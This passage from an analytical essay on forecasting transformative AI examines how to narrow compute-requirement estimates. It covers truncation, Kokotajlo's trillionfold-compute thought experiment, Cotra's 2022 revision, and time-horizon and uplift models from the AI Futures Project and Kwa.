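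That model assumes that knowledge accumulates, so the compute needed to build AI with the most efficient known method keeps falling. This is a reasonable assumption about the compute actually needed, but Cotra's estimate of that amount could be too low to begin with. A new method could also need more compute than people now expect. As *Biological Anchors* points out, deep learning needed far more than Moravec had imagined, and his forecast was too early.

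Karnofsky lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2060 from 60–65% to 50%. This is justified if it reflects how rarely technology has transformed the world within a few decades, but not if it is just a penalty for being unsure. A commenter on his reply to Yudkowsky argued that the burden of proof is different when deciding what to do, because preparing too late could be much worse than preparing too early. Karnofsky agreed. His median was about 2060, but he said he often acted as though transformative AI were 10 to 15 years away, partly because he thought his work would matter most if it were.

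## Ruling out the low and high ends of the range

A forecaster who does not know how much compute transformative AI requires can still narrow the range. They can rule out amounts that developers have already used without producing transformative AI, and amounts so large that almost any approach would succeed with less. Truncation means setting the probability of these amounts to zero and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

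### How Cotra removed the low end

Some of the original hypotheses, especially the lifetime one, gave real probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra corrected for this in three steps:

1. She set the probability of a requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, to about zero.
2. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, she weakened the evidence evenly with each order of magnitude. A requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore keeps a quarter of its original probability, 10²⁵ keeps half and 10²⁶ keeps three quarters.
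3. She left amounts above 10²⁷ FLOP alone, then rescaled each distribution to sum to one.

This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime hypothesis, 10% in the short-horizon hypothesis and less than 5% in each of the others.

The second step depends on what companies would have done if they had expected a large profit. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and companies would probably have paid far more. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost about $10 billion. If a run slightly larger than AlphaStar's were enough, Cotra would expect some company to have trained a transformative model already, or at least models with a massive economic impact. She calls this an "efficient markets" argument, after the idea that investors rarely pass up easy profits.

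But companies can only pursue profits they foresee. If they had wrongly believed that larger runs were a waste of money, nobody would have tried one, and the lack of results would be weak evidence about whether one would have worked. Developers have since tried larger runs, and the largest known, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly reaches the top of Cotra's band of partial evidence and used better methods than those of 2020. A forecaster today can rule out most of that band from the results of actual runs, without relying on companies' foresight.

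A hypothesis that loses probability this way should also lose weight relative to the others. Otherwise the 30% removed from the lifetime hypothesis would just move to higher amounts of compute within that hypothesis, which would keep its full weight despite having been partly wrong. Cotra used her judgement to account for this when she chose her weights. She describes the evidence against the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of two, although losing 30% of its probability justifies a factor of only about 1.4.

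The truncation removed between 4% and 7% of her total probability, calculated backwards from her final weights. It made little difference in 2020 because developers had barely entered the range.

### Three orders crossed without success

Truncation matters more once developers have crossed a larger part of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude. Developers then cross three of those orders, and transformative AI does not arrive. The forecaster removes the three orders and spreads their 25% probability over the other nine:

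| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders still possible | 12 | 9 |
| Standard deviation, in orders | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Median distance still to go, in orders | 6 | 4.5 |
| Chance that the next order is enough | 8.3% | 11.1% |

Compute has risen by three orders of magnitude, but the median distance falls by only 1.5 because the failures also raise the median requirement by 1.5. If compute grows by one order a year, the median date was six years away at the start and is 4.5 years away three years later, so the forecast has slipped by 18 months. A forecaster who updates correctly will keep postponing the date for as long as transformative AI doesn't arrive, so the receding forecasts that critics sometimes mock can be the result of correct updating.

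This calculation requires tracking compute, because the forecaster has to know that developers have crossed three orders of magnitude rather than one or five. The estimate of today's compute can be rough, though. An error of a factor of two changes the median distance by 0.15 orders of magnitude, or about two months of growth, and the standard deviation by less than 0.1.

Assuming a growth rate instead of measuring it can cause a larger error. Over three years, growth of 3.6 times a year covers 1.7 orders of magnitude, while growth of 10.7 times a year covers 3.1. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate when the faster one was true would put the median distance at 5.2 orders instead of 4.5.

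Truncation narrows a bell-shaped distribution less. If the requirement is 10 ± 4 orders of magnitude away, crossing the first three removes only about 4% of the probability and reduces the standard deviation from 4 to about 3.7.

For Cotra's distribution, the answer depends mainly on how fast methods have improved. Her requirement assumes 2020 methods, so the forecaster has to convert today's largest run into its 2020 equivalent, or effective compute, before removing everything below that amount. The next table does both for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using the bell-shaped approximation from earlier sections, with a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and a standard deviation of 4.6 orders of magnitude.

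| Algorithmic progress per year since 2020 | Effective compute now, in FLOP | Probability removed | Median distance still to go, in orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10% | 6.5 |
| 3× | 4 × 10²⁹ | 14% | 5.7 |
| 10× | 5 × 10³² | 35% | 3.9 |
| 50× | 8 × 10³⁶ | 70% | 2.4 |

A factor-of-two error in raw FLOP would change the probability ruled out by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, whereas the rate of algorithmic progress changes it by up to 60 percentage points.

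In the last row, a forecaster accepts both Cotra's distribution and the fastest rate, at which effective compute has already passed Cotra's median. Truncating the distribution raises the median requirement by almost five orders of magnitude, to about 2 × 10³⁹ FLOP. A revision this large should also make the forecaster doubt the two assumptions. Perhaps methods have improved 50-fold a year on the tasks that researchers measure but much more slowly on the ones that matter for transformative AI.

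### When non-arrival is weak evidence

Ruling out an amount of compute entirely assumes that we would know by now if it were enough for transformative AI. That assumption is safe for 10²³ FLOP, which many developers have used in many ways over several years, but less safe for the largest training runs, which are recent and few.

One reason is that finding uses for a model takes time. A model might be able to transform the economy when its training ends, but companies would still have to build products around it and reorganise their work. Developers may also need to work out how to combine many copies of it or give it tools before anyone sees what it can do.

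A forecaster can allow for this by estimating, for each order of magnitude already crossed, the chance that success would have been apparent by now. Suppose that chance is 100% for the oldest of the three crossed orders, 80% for the next and 30% for the newest. These orders then keep 0%, 20% and 70% of their original probability. After rescaling, the chance that the requirement is below the amount developers have already used is 9%. Cotra's fading band uses similar arithmetic, but her doubt is about runs that nobody had attempted.

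Changes in method also weaken the evidence, because a failed run tests only one training method, while the requirement depends on the best one available. If a model trained to predict the next word fails, the same compute might still be enough if developers used it to train a smaller model with feedback every few hours. A failed run with 2026 methods shows that the same raw compute would not have been enough in 2020, provided that newer methods are at least as good, but it doesn't directly test what 2020 methods could do with more. Any claim about larger amounts depends on how much extra compute would make up for the older methods, which is the source of the wide differences in the table.

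The definition of success can also be unclear. A forecaster who defines transformative AI as a year of economic growth above 15% can check official statistics, but will learn the answer late. A forecaster who defines it as AI that can automate essentially all scientific work has to judge how much of that work current systems can do. Two forecasters using this second definition might look at the same systems and disagree about whether to rule out an order of magnitude.

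Truncation also treats all failures alike. A run that produced nothing useful and a run that automated a third of scientific work would both count as failures, but the second would suggest that the requirement is close. The section "Narrowing the range from what AI systems can already do" covers this kind of evidence.

### What a trillion times more compute could do

Nobody can rule out the high end by experiment, because no developer can afford that much compute. Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* tries to rule it out by argument. It imagines that a fairy gives developers 10³⁵ FLOP, and describes five projects they could attempt with that compute and the ideas of 2020.

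| Project | How it would use the compute |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Enlarge AlphaStar to the size of a human brain and train it on the 30,000 games in the Steam library, as well as on predicting text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters on the world's text, audio and video, then organise it into "bureaucracies" that break tasks into parts, and breed the best ones |
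| Crystal Nights | Re-run evolution in a virtual world, with shortcuts |
| Skunkworks | Search automatically for better engineering designs, testing each in very detailed simulations |
| Neuromorph | Build rough simulations of a human brain and adjust them over many generations until they learn |

Neuromorph starts from a neuron model that needs 1.2 million FLOP per second. At that rate, simulating a brain would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 10²⁵ FLOP for a simulated year. With 10³⁵ FLOP, developers could run roughly 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, each for one simulated year.

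Crystal Nights is further from fitting the budget. Cotra estimates that evolution took 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the project would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo thinks this may be possible. The designers could start with large-brained land animals instead of worms, remove the physical disadvantages of a big brain, raise the mutation rate, and scatter monoliths around the simulated world that feed creatures for solving puzzles.

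Skunkworks has a small precedent. One of NASA's spacecraft flew with antennas designed by evolutionary search. In tests, a pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair that a contractor had designed conventionally. The evolved antennas also took less work to produce.

Kokotajlo gives a 90% probability that transformative AI would appear in the fairy's world by the end of 2020. He would say 99% if he weren't allowing for unknown problems and other people's views.

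Kokotajlo's confidence comes partly from having five different projects. If each had an even chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 97%. But they share assumptions, so they could fail together. He later put the chance that scaling laws would level off within about six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%. In that case Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail, and OmegaStar might too. The other three would be less affected, but they attracted the most specific technical objections.

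Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had done the Neuromorph project for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms are unusually hard to simulate for their size, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, whereas a human brain has far too many neurons for that. Shah answered that even if this made the worm 100 times harder to simulate, it would cost only $300. He expected a human-scale attempt to produce gibberish, because researchers would have to search over too many unknown details, such as how neurons connect and where inputs go.

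Shah's objection is strong because it applies the project's own logic at a scale people can afford. Kokotajlo conceded that Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to succeed, though he still gave it a better than 50% chance. A former neuroscientist in the same discussion was more optimistic and thought simplified brain models could succeed with far less than a trillionfold increase in compute.

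Theme_arrow, a commenter who works in aerospace, objected to Skunkworks because engineers often lack good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity. The commenter argued that simulating poorly understood physics in more detail doesn't make the results much more accurate. Kokotajlo basically agreed, but he thought Crystal Nights would suffer less because its world only has to be complex enough to reward intelligence, not physically accurate. Simulating even a simplified world takes compute, though, and Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves that compute out.

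Other readers asked what the systems would do once built. Zach Stein-Perlman could not see how a model trained on games would automate much of the economy or speed up AI research. Kokotajlo thought OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would be able to plan, understand their own situation and accelerate research, but acknowledged that he had described how developers would train the systems and left readers to infer what they could do. Of the five systems, Amp(GPT-7) most resembles the language models developers have since built, which use tools and divide up work.

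The list also leaves out some uses of compute. David Krueger, another AI researcher, suggested that developers would do better to use it to search for new learning algorithms than to enlarge existing networks. He put the chance that current methods were already close to the best possible at about 15%. If he is right, the chance of success with 10³⁵ FLOP is higher than an estimate based on the five projects alone.

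Readers who are less convinced than Kokotajlo can still arrive at early dates. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra used, gave a 65% chance that twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough and a 25% chance that six would. Kokotajlo inferred that Carlsmith's median was about ten, entered that figure in the interactive version of Davidson's model, and got a median date of 2033.

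A high probability that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough doesn't imply that anyone will ever use that much. Vasco Grilo calculated that performing 10³⁵ FLOP would take almost three times the electricity the world generated in 2022, even with computers near the theoretical limit of efficiency, assuming a million bit erasures per FLOP. If the requirement with 2020 methods is near 10³⁵, most of the remaining progress will have to come from better methods. The thought experiment is meant to reduce the probability assigned to even larger requirements.

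### An upper bound from scaling laws

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach, whose date forecasts appeared in "Testing how far each input moves the forecast", estimates an upper bound without imagining particular projects. It uses scaling laws to predict how closely a language model's output will match human text as training compute rises. If the match were so close that a judge could not tell the two apart over the length of a scientific paper, the model could presumably do the intellectual work of writing one. The compute needed for such a match is an upper bound because other ways of doing the work may need less compute than imitating people almost perfectly.

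The compute needed depends on how long a model's text must pass as human writing. As a simplified example, suppose each word raises a perfect judge's odds that a machine wrote the text by 1%. The odds reach 100 to 1 after about 460 words, or about 4,600 words if each word raises them by only 0.1%. If every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between model and human by 30%, making the text convincing for ten times as long takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

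Uncertainty about how long the imitation has to last therefore affects this estimate much as horizon length affects Cotra's model. A human judge would notice less than a perfect one, which lowers the compute requirement. But the bound depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the models used to fit it and on there being enough text to train on. It also assumes that the text records the work behind it, but a finished paper leaves out most of the failed experiments, so a model could learn to write convincing papers without learning to make discoveries.

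### Where the removed probability should go

Suppose a reader accepts that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough and moves probability from amounts above it to amounts below it. If all of that probability goes just below 10³⁵ FLOP, the forecast for the next decade hardly changes, but spreading it over all the lower amounts makes an early date more likely. Kokotajlo argued for spreading it in the discussion of *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, a critique of his post.

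In his example, someone hears that a bridge is going up near Kokotajlo's home town and has no idea where between 10² and 10⁹ tons the steel it needs will fall. Then they learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. They should rule out larger amounts, but they have no reason to think the local bridge will come close to the record. If their probability was spread evenly over the seven orders of magnitude, the chance that the bridge needs less than 1,000 tons should rise from 14% to 27%.

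One reviewer was not persuaded that this applied to AI, arguing that showing how to make a product for a trillion dollars is no evidence that anyone can make it for a million. The five projects seemed to need roughly the full trillion-fold increase in compute, so the reviewer would add probability near that point but not at smaller increases. The reviewer thought that choosing twelve orders of magnitude for the thought experiment might even suggest that six would not be enough. Kokotajlo accepted that readers could be suspicious of the choice, but said he had other reasons for it and that the argument would have worked almost as well with ten.

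Another participant used two coins to show that proportional rescaling can give the wrong answer. A player tosses both and scores 1 if the first lands heads (50% likely), 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads (25%), and 3 if both land tails (25%). The player then learns that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3.

| Score | Before | Proportional rescaling | Correct answer |
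|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

All the probability from a score of 3 moves to a score of 2, because the two coins are independent. Kokotajlo pointed out that the news also rules out half the ways of scoring 1, those in which the second coin landed tails. Removing every excluded combination and rescaling the rest gives the correct answer. The error is to treat a score of 1 as a single possibility that the news doesn't affect.

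He then described how AI might have the same structure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that researchers find new ideas that bring the compute requirement within six orders of magnitude, and an independent 60% chance that current methods will work with seven to twelve. The probabilities are then 20% for the first six orders, 48% for the next six, and 32% for a higher requirement, which applies if neither is true. If the thought experiment convinces someone that current methods will work, the first probability should stay at 20% and the second should rise to 80%, whereas proportional rescaling would give 29% and 71%.

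Kokotajlo doubted that the real case was so simple. If current methods scale, they might need anywhere from one to twelve orders of magnitude more compute, so evidence that they scale also supports small requirements. He thought that someone who saw an 80% chance that twelve more orders would be enough should see at least a 50% chance for nine and about a 25% chance for six.

He also argued that the alternative requires an implausibly sharp peak. Someone who puts 80% probability within twelve orders but only 20% within six must put the other 60% between six and twelve. He drew such a distribution, which rose steadily through the first twelve orders and then dropped. He asked why anyone so ignorant about AI should consider eleven orders much more likely than thirteen.

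The reviewer answered that if a trillion times more compute were not enough, something would have to be fundamentally wrong with the approach, and one more order of magnitude would be unlikely to fix it. That is a good reason to assign a low probability to thirteen orders, but not to assign a high one to eleven or twelve. The argument that twelve orders would be enough is nearly as convincing for ten or eleven, so it should also move some probability from the top of the permitted range to the bottom.

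The participant who proposed the coins eventually expected the probability of small requirements to rise somewhat, but by less than proportional rescaling would give. That seems right, because each remaining possibility should gain or lose probability according to how strongly it predicted the evidence. Proportional rescaling is valid when they all predicted it equally well.

The record bridge meets this condition, because its weight would be the same whatever the local bridge needs. The low end of the compute range also meets it if the only evidence is that a run failed, because a run at 10²⁶ FLOP would certainly fail whether the requirement is 10³⁰ or 10³⁸. The thought experiment meets it only for someone whose reasons for expecting a small requirement are closely tied to their reasons for expecting current methods to scale.

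The dispute matters less now than it did in 2021, because developers have already covered many of the orders of magnitude in question. If methods have improved threefold a year, effective compute has risen by a little over six orders of magnitude from AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave a 20% chance that the compute needed for transformative AI lay within the first six orders above AlphaStar, 30% that it lay within the next six, and 50% that it lay beyond. The next table shows how the thought experiment might have changed those probabilities, and what remains of them once the first six orders have failed to produce transformative AI.

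| | First six orders | Next six | Beyond | Next six, after the first six fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original view | 20% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| 80% within twelve orders, rescaled in proportion | 32% | 48% | 20% | 71% |
| 80% within twelve orders, with the gain all in the next six | 20% | 60% | 20% | 75% |

In 2020, the two methods of moving the probability differed by 12 percentage points on the first six orders of magnitude, and the proportional method put more probability on early dates. After the failures, they differ by about four points on the next six orders, and the proportional method gives the lower figure. Accepting or rejecting the thought experiment still changes the answer by more than 30 points.

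## Narrowing the range from what AI systems can already do

Truncation uses only the fact that transformative AI has not arrived, so it can't show whether the true requirement is one or eight orders of magnitude above the compute already used. Partial success gives forecasters more information. If AI systems can do a fifth of the work at a known amount of compute, a forecaster can estimate how much higher the full requirement is, provided they have some idea how much more compute the other four fifths will take.

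Suppose a forecaster thinks the compute requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next nine orders of magnitude, which gives a standard deviation of 2.6 orders. They then learn that today's systems can do 20% of the work, and they believe the rest will take 4 ± 2 orders more. This lowers the standard deviation to about 1.8, but the size of the reduction depends on how uncertain they are about the remaining compute. If they thought the rest would take 4 ± 6 orders, the standard deviation would fall only to 2.5.

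### Cotra's revision of 2022

Two years after finishing her report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI a decade earlier. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the change with other forecasters that August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which she gave a 15% chance | 2036 | 2030 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median year | 2050 | 2040 |
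| Years over which her probability rises from 10% to 60% | 2032 to 2064 | 2026 to 2050 |

The last row narrowed by a quarter, from 32 years to 24. Her main reasons, roughly in her own order of importance, were these:

1. She lowered the bar. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly all remote work, especially science. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. If people need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI developers who work ten times faster need one.
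2. She no longer thought the first transformative model had to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which had been her main argument for long horizons. Programming gives quick feedback, and the code itself records much of the reasoning behind it.
3. She gave more weight to simply enlarging a language model, with feedback about once a second. Her short-horizon hypothesis had assumed an average of 32 seconds, so this lowers the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude.
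4. She expected profits and partial automation to speed up research.
5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.
6. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

Only the fifth reason is about what AI systems could do, and it ranked near the bottom. Cotra had not followed particular abilities closely, because a method based on brains gave her no clear idea of how well a model the size of a mouse's brain should write code. Most of the revision came from moving the target closer. The sixth reason was an error about compute per dollar in 2020, equivalent to about eight years of hardware improvement at the rate she had assumed.

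One commenter objected to the lower bar, arguing that two of the benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple methods and a massive amount of compute, so replacing the human researchers would not by itself produce many more such results. Other commenters noticed that Cotra's probabilities dropped from almost 4% a year in the late 2030s to 1% a year in the 2040s. She answered that spending could not keep rising so quickly, so her forecast still depended on how fast compute would grow.

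### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In his 2023 model, Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them would require increasing effective compute by four orders of magnitude. He allowed six orders of magnitude for going from 1% to 100%, which leaves two for going from 1% to 20%.

Davidson used the gap to work down from the requirement for full automation, which he took from Cotra's distribution, and estimated how much earlier partial automation would begin. Crox worked up from the systems of late 2024. This approach needs no comparison with the brain, but the forecaster has to judge what share of the work current systems can do. Someone who put that share at 10% instead of Crox's 2.5% would get a requirement about one order of magnitude lower, if each doubling of the share takes the same increase in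 compute.

That disagreement is small compared with the range of the anchors. The four orders of magnitude are harder to check, because AI has not yet gone from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing 100%.

### Using time horizons to set the requirement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, replaced this judgement with an extrapolation. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The group considers these measurements better evidence about the compute requirement than comparisons with the brain.

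Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives each AI model about eight attempts at each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 80%, is shorter.

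The forecast concerns an automated coder, meaning an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how effective compute has grown over time, and match it to the time horizons of the models released along the way.
2. Choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need.
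3. Extend the relationship to that horizon and read off the effective compute.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve for the share of coding that AI can do, so that it agrees with how much AI helps programmers today and reaches 100% at the amount found in step 3.
5. Simulate future progress, with AI speeding up the research as it takes over more of the coding.

Step 3 produces a compute requirement, as Cotra's formula does. The original model uses time horizons only to produce this requirement, and a forecaster could replace them with a biological anchor.

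The second step leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Lifland estimated the necessary horizon at about 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo estimated three years and later one. One year and 125 years are seven doublings apart. Kwa has estimated that an eightfold increase in time horizon corresponds to about 45 times as much effective compute, so the compute requirements for these two horizons differ by 3.8 orders of magnitude.

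AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both forecasters' dates earlier, mainly because horizons had been growing faster than they thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced his required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which moved his forecast about six months earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

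| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

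A forecast can have a precise median and still span a wide range. At the end of 2025, Lifland's median was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. Up to then, the choice of model had also affected the forecasts more than the data had. When the group replaced its earlier 2025 model, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later. It attributed most of the change to better modelling, such as allowing for diminishing returns to research, and less of it to new evidence.

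### A parameter worth 21 years

In his note for METR, Kwa points out a serious weakness in this method. Changing one parameter, which describes how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Let d be the effort that each doubling takes as a multiple of the one before. The total effort for n doublings, counting the first as one unit, is

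1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d).

If d is 1, every doubling takes the same effort and the horizon grows exponentially. If d is 0.9, infinitely many doublings together take only ten times the effort of the first. The next table assumes the first doubling takes four months, effective compute grows at a steady rate, and the horizon starts at one working day.

| d | First 4 doublings | 8 doublings, to about a year | 15 doublings, to about 130 years |
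|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 months | 23 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 16 months | 32 months | 60 months |
| 1.05 | 17 months | 38 months | 86 months |

After four doublings, the three cases are only about three months apart. After fifteen, they are four and a half years apart, or more if compute growth slows before then. So a forecaster who has seen only the first few doublings can hardly tell which case is true.

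Kokotajlo prefers a value below 1 because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. When he switched to a purely exponential trend in December 2025 and kept his other inputs, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential trend gave 2030. Another user who set the parameter to 1 got 2042.

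The measurements are too noisy to settle the matter. Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little with which to set an upper limit. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, about as many as the first column of the table. METR (2026) also found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

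Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons came from crossing this easy stretch, so a forecaster who estimates d from the whole record may be measuring an artifact of the scale.

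### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa leaves time horizons out. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and connects effective compute directly to the share of AI research and development that AI can do:

f = σ(v(ln(C × S) − ln E)).

- f is the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can do.
- C is compute, and S is the gain from better algorithms, so C × S is the effective compute of the best AI.
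- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v is the speed of automation, meaning how strongly f responds to more effective compute.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm.

When C × S equals E, the expression inside σ is zero and f is 50%. For f to reach 99%, the expression has to rise to ln 99, or about 4.6, which requires effective compute of 99^(1/v) times E. That is an increase of almost exactly two orders of magnitude for each unit of 1/v. Kwa assumes that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50% to 99% takes between 3.0 and 8.4 orders of magnitude. His colleague David Rein would start the range at 2.1, which would raise the minimum to 4.2 orders.

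In Kwa's model, at the start of 2026, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve fivefold a year, a combined gain of 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, covering the distance would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Research also speeds up as AI takes over more of it. Human researchers concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of research tasks automated. This multiplier rises from 2 at 50% automation to 100 at 99%. But because research also needs compute and labour has strongly diminishing returns, this fiftyfold increase makes research only about 1.5 to 4 times faster.

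The median date for 99% automation is late 2032. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the two parameters that delay it most are 1/v, which is higher when automation is slower, and β, which measures how much harder it gets to improve algorithms as they become more efficient. Slow automation alone pushes the median into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and even a high β of 0.9 gives 2034. The other parameters have modest effects.

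Kwa also thinks AI was already doing 25% to 50% of the tasks at the start of 2026. If his ranges peak in the middle, the distance from there to 99% is about 6.3 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 1.25, much smaller than the 4.6 in the earlier approximation to Cotra's distribution. But Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little before 2025.

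### Whether uplift gives a tighter forecast

Kwa argued that rough estimates of uplift would give much tighter intervals than time horizons do. In his model, uplift is another way of expressing how much AI has automated. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, people get 1/(1 − f) times as much done, so an uplift of 1.6 means that AI does 37.5% of the work.

One of the AI Futures Model's authors doubted this. Kwa replied that if, for example, uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026 and AI did at most 20% of the work a year earlier, automation must be rising quickly enough to rule out the very late dates. On the same curve, AI would do 95% of AI research by the time its horizon reached 14 years of human work, well below Lifland's 125. Kwa thought this should rule out a date like 2049. The author answered that there was too little evidence about current uplift, its trend, or whether automation follows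 this kind of curve. They agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026, but may have disagreed about how likely that was.

The author also said that the model's estimate of uplift should have been 1.8, not 1.6. The next table shows how much this small correction matters, using Kwa's formula and his estimate that effective compute grew 45-fold over the year.

| Uplift, start of 2026 | Share automated, start of 2025 | Orders from 50% to 99% | Years at the same pace |
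|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| 1.8 | 20% | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 1.6 | 10% | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.8 | 10% | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The author was right that uplift did not determine the distance, because nobody could measure uplift precisely enough in early 2026 to choose between these rows. Kwa was also right that even weak evidence sets an upper limit on the distance. If AI could do at most 20% at the start of 2025, and uplift has since reached at least 1.6, the first row is the slowest case the formula allows.

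By August the AI Futures Project had come round to using uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it their favourite method, and added it to the model alongside time horizons and revenue. In a simplified version, they assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

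| Change | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The first two changes span roughly the range of present uplift that Kokotajlo considered plausible, from a METR study of programmers to a survey of Anthropic's staff. They move the date by about two and a half years, a much smaller range than 2028 to 2049. The full model was similarly precise. Its uplift-based forecast for Kokotajlo's inputs, as quoted by a reader of AI Futures Project, gave a median of October 2027, a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

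The evidence for the doubling time is thin, though. It comes mostly from surveys at Anthropic, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may be due to the change of measure. AI Futures Project allows for staff overestimating their uplift, but assumes the bias has not grown much. METR's study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

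Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same person chose the inputs for each method and the methods share the rest of the model. Another reader questioned the threshold because AI, however much it speeds up programmers, produces nothing without them unless it can also work alone. The reader wanted direct evidence of independent work. One reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how much it has yet to take over.

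### What METR found at Anthropic

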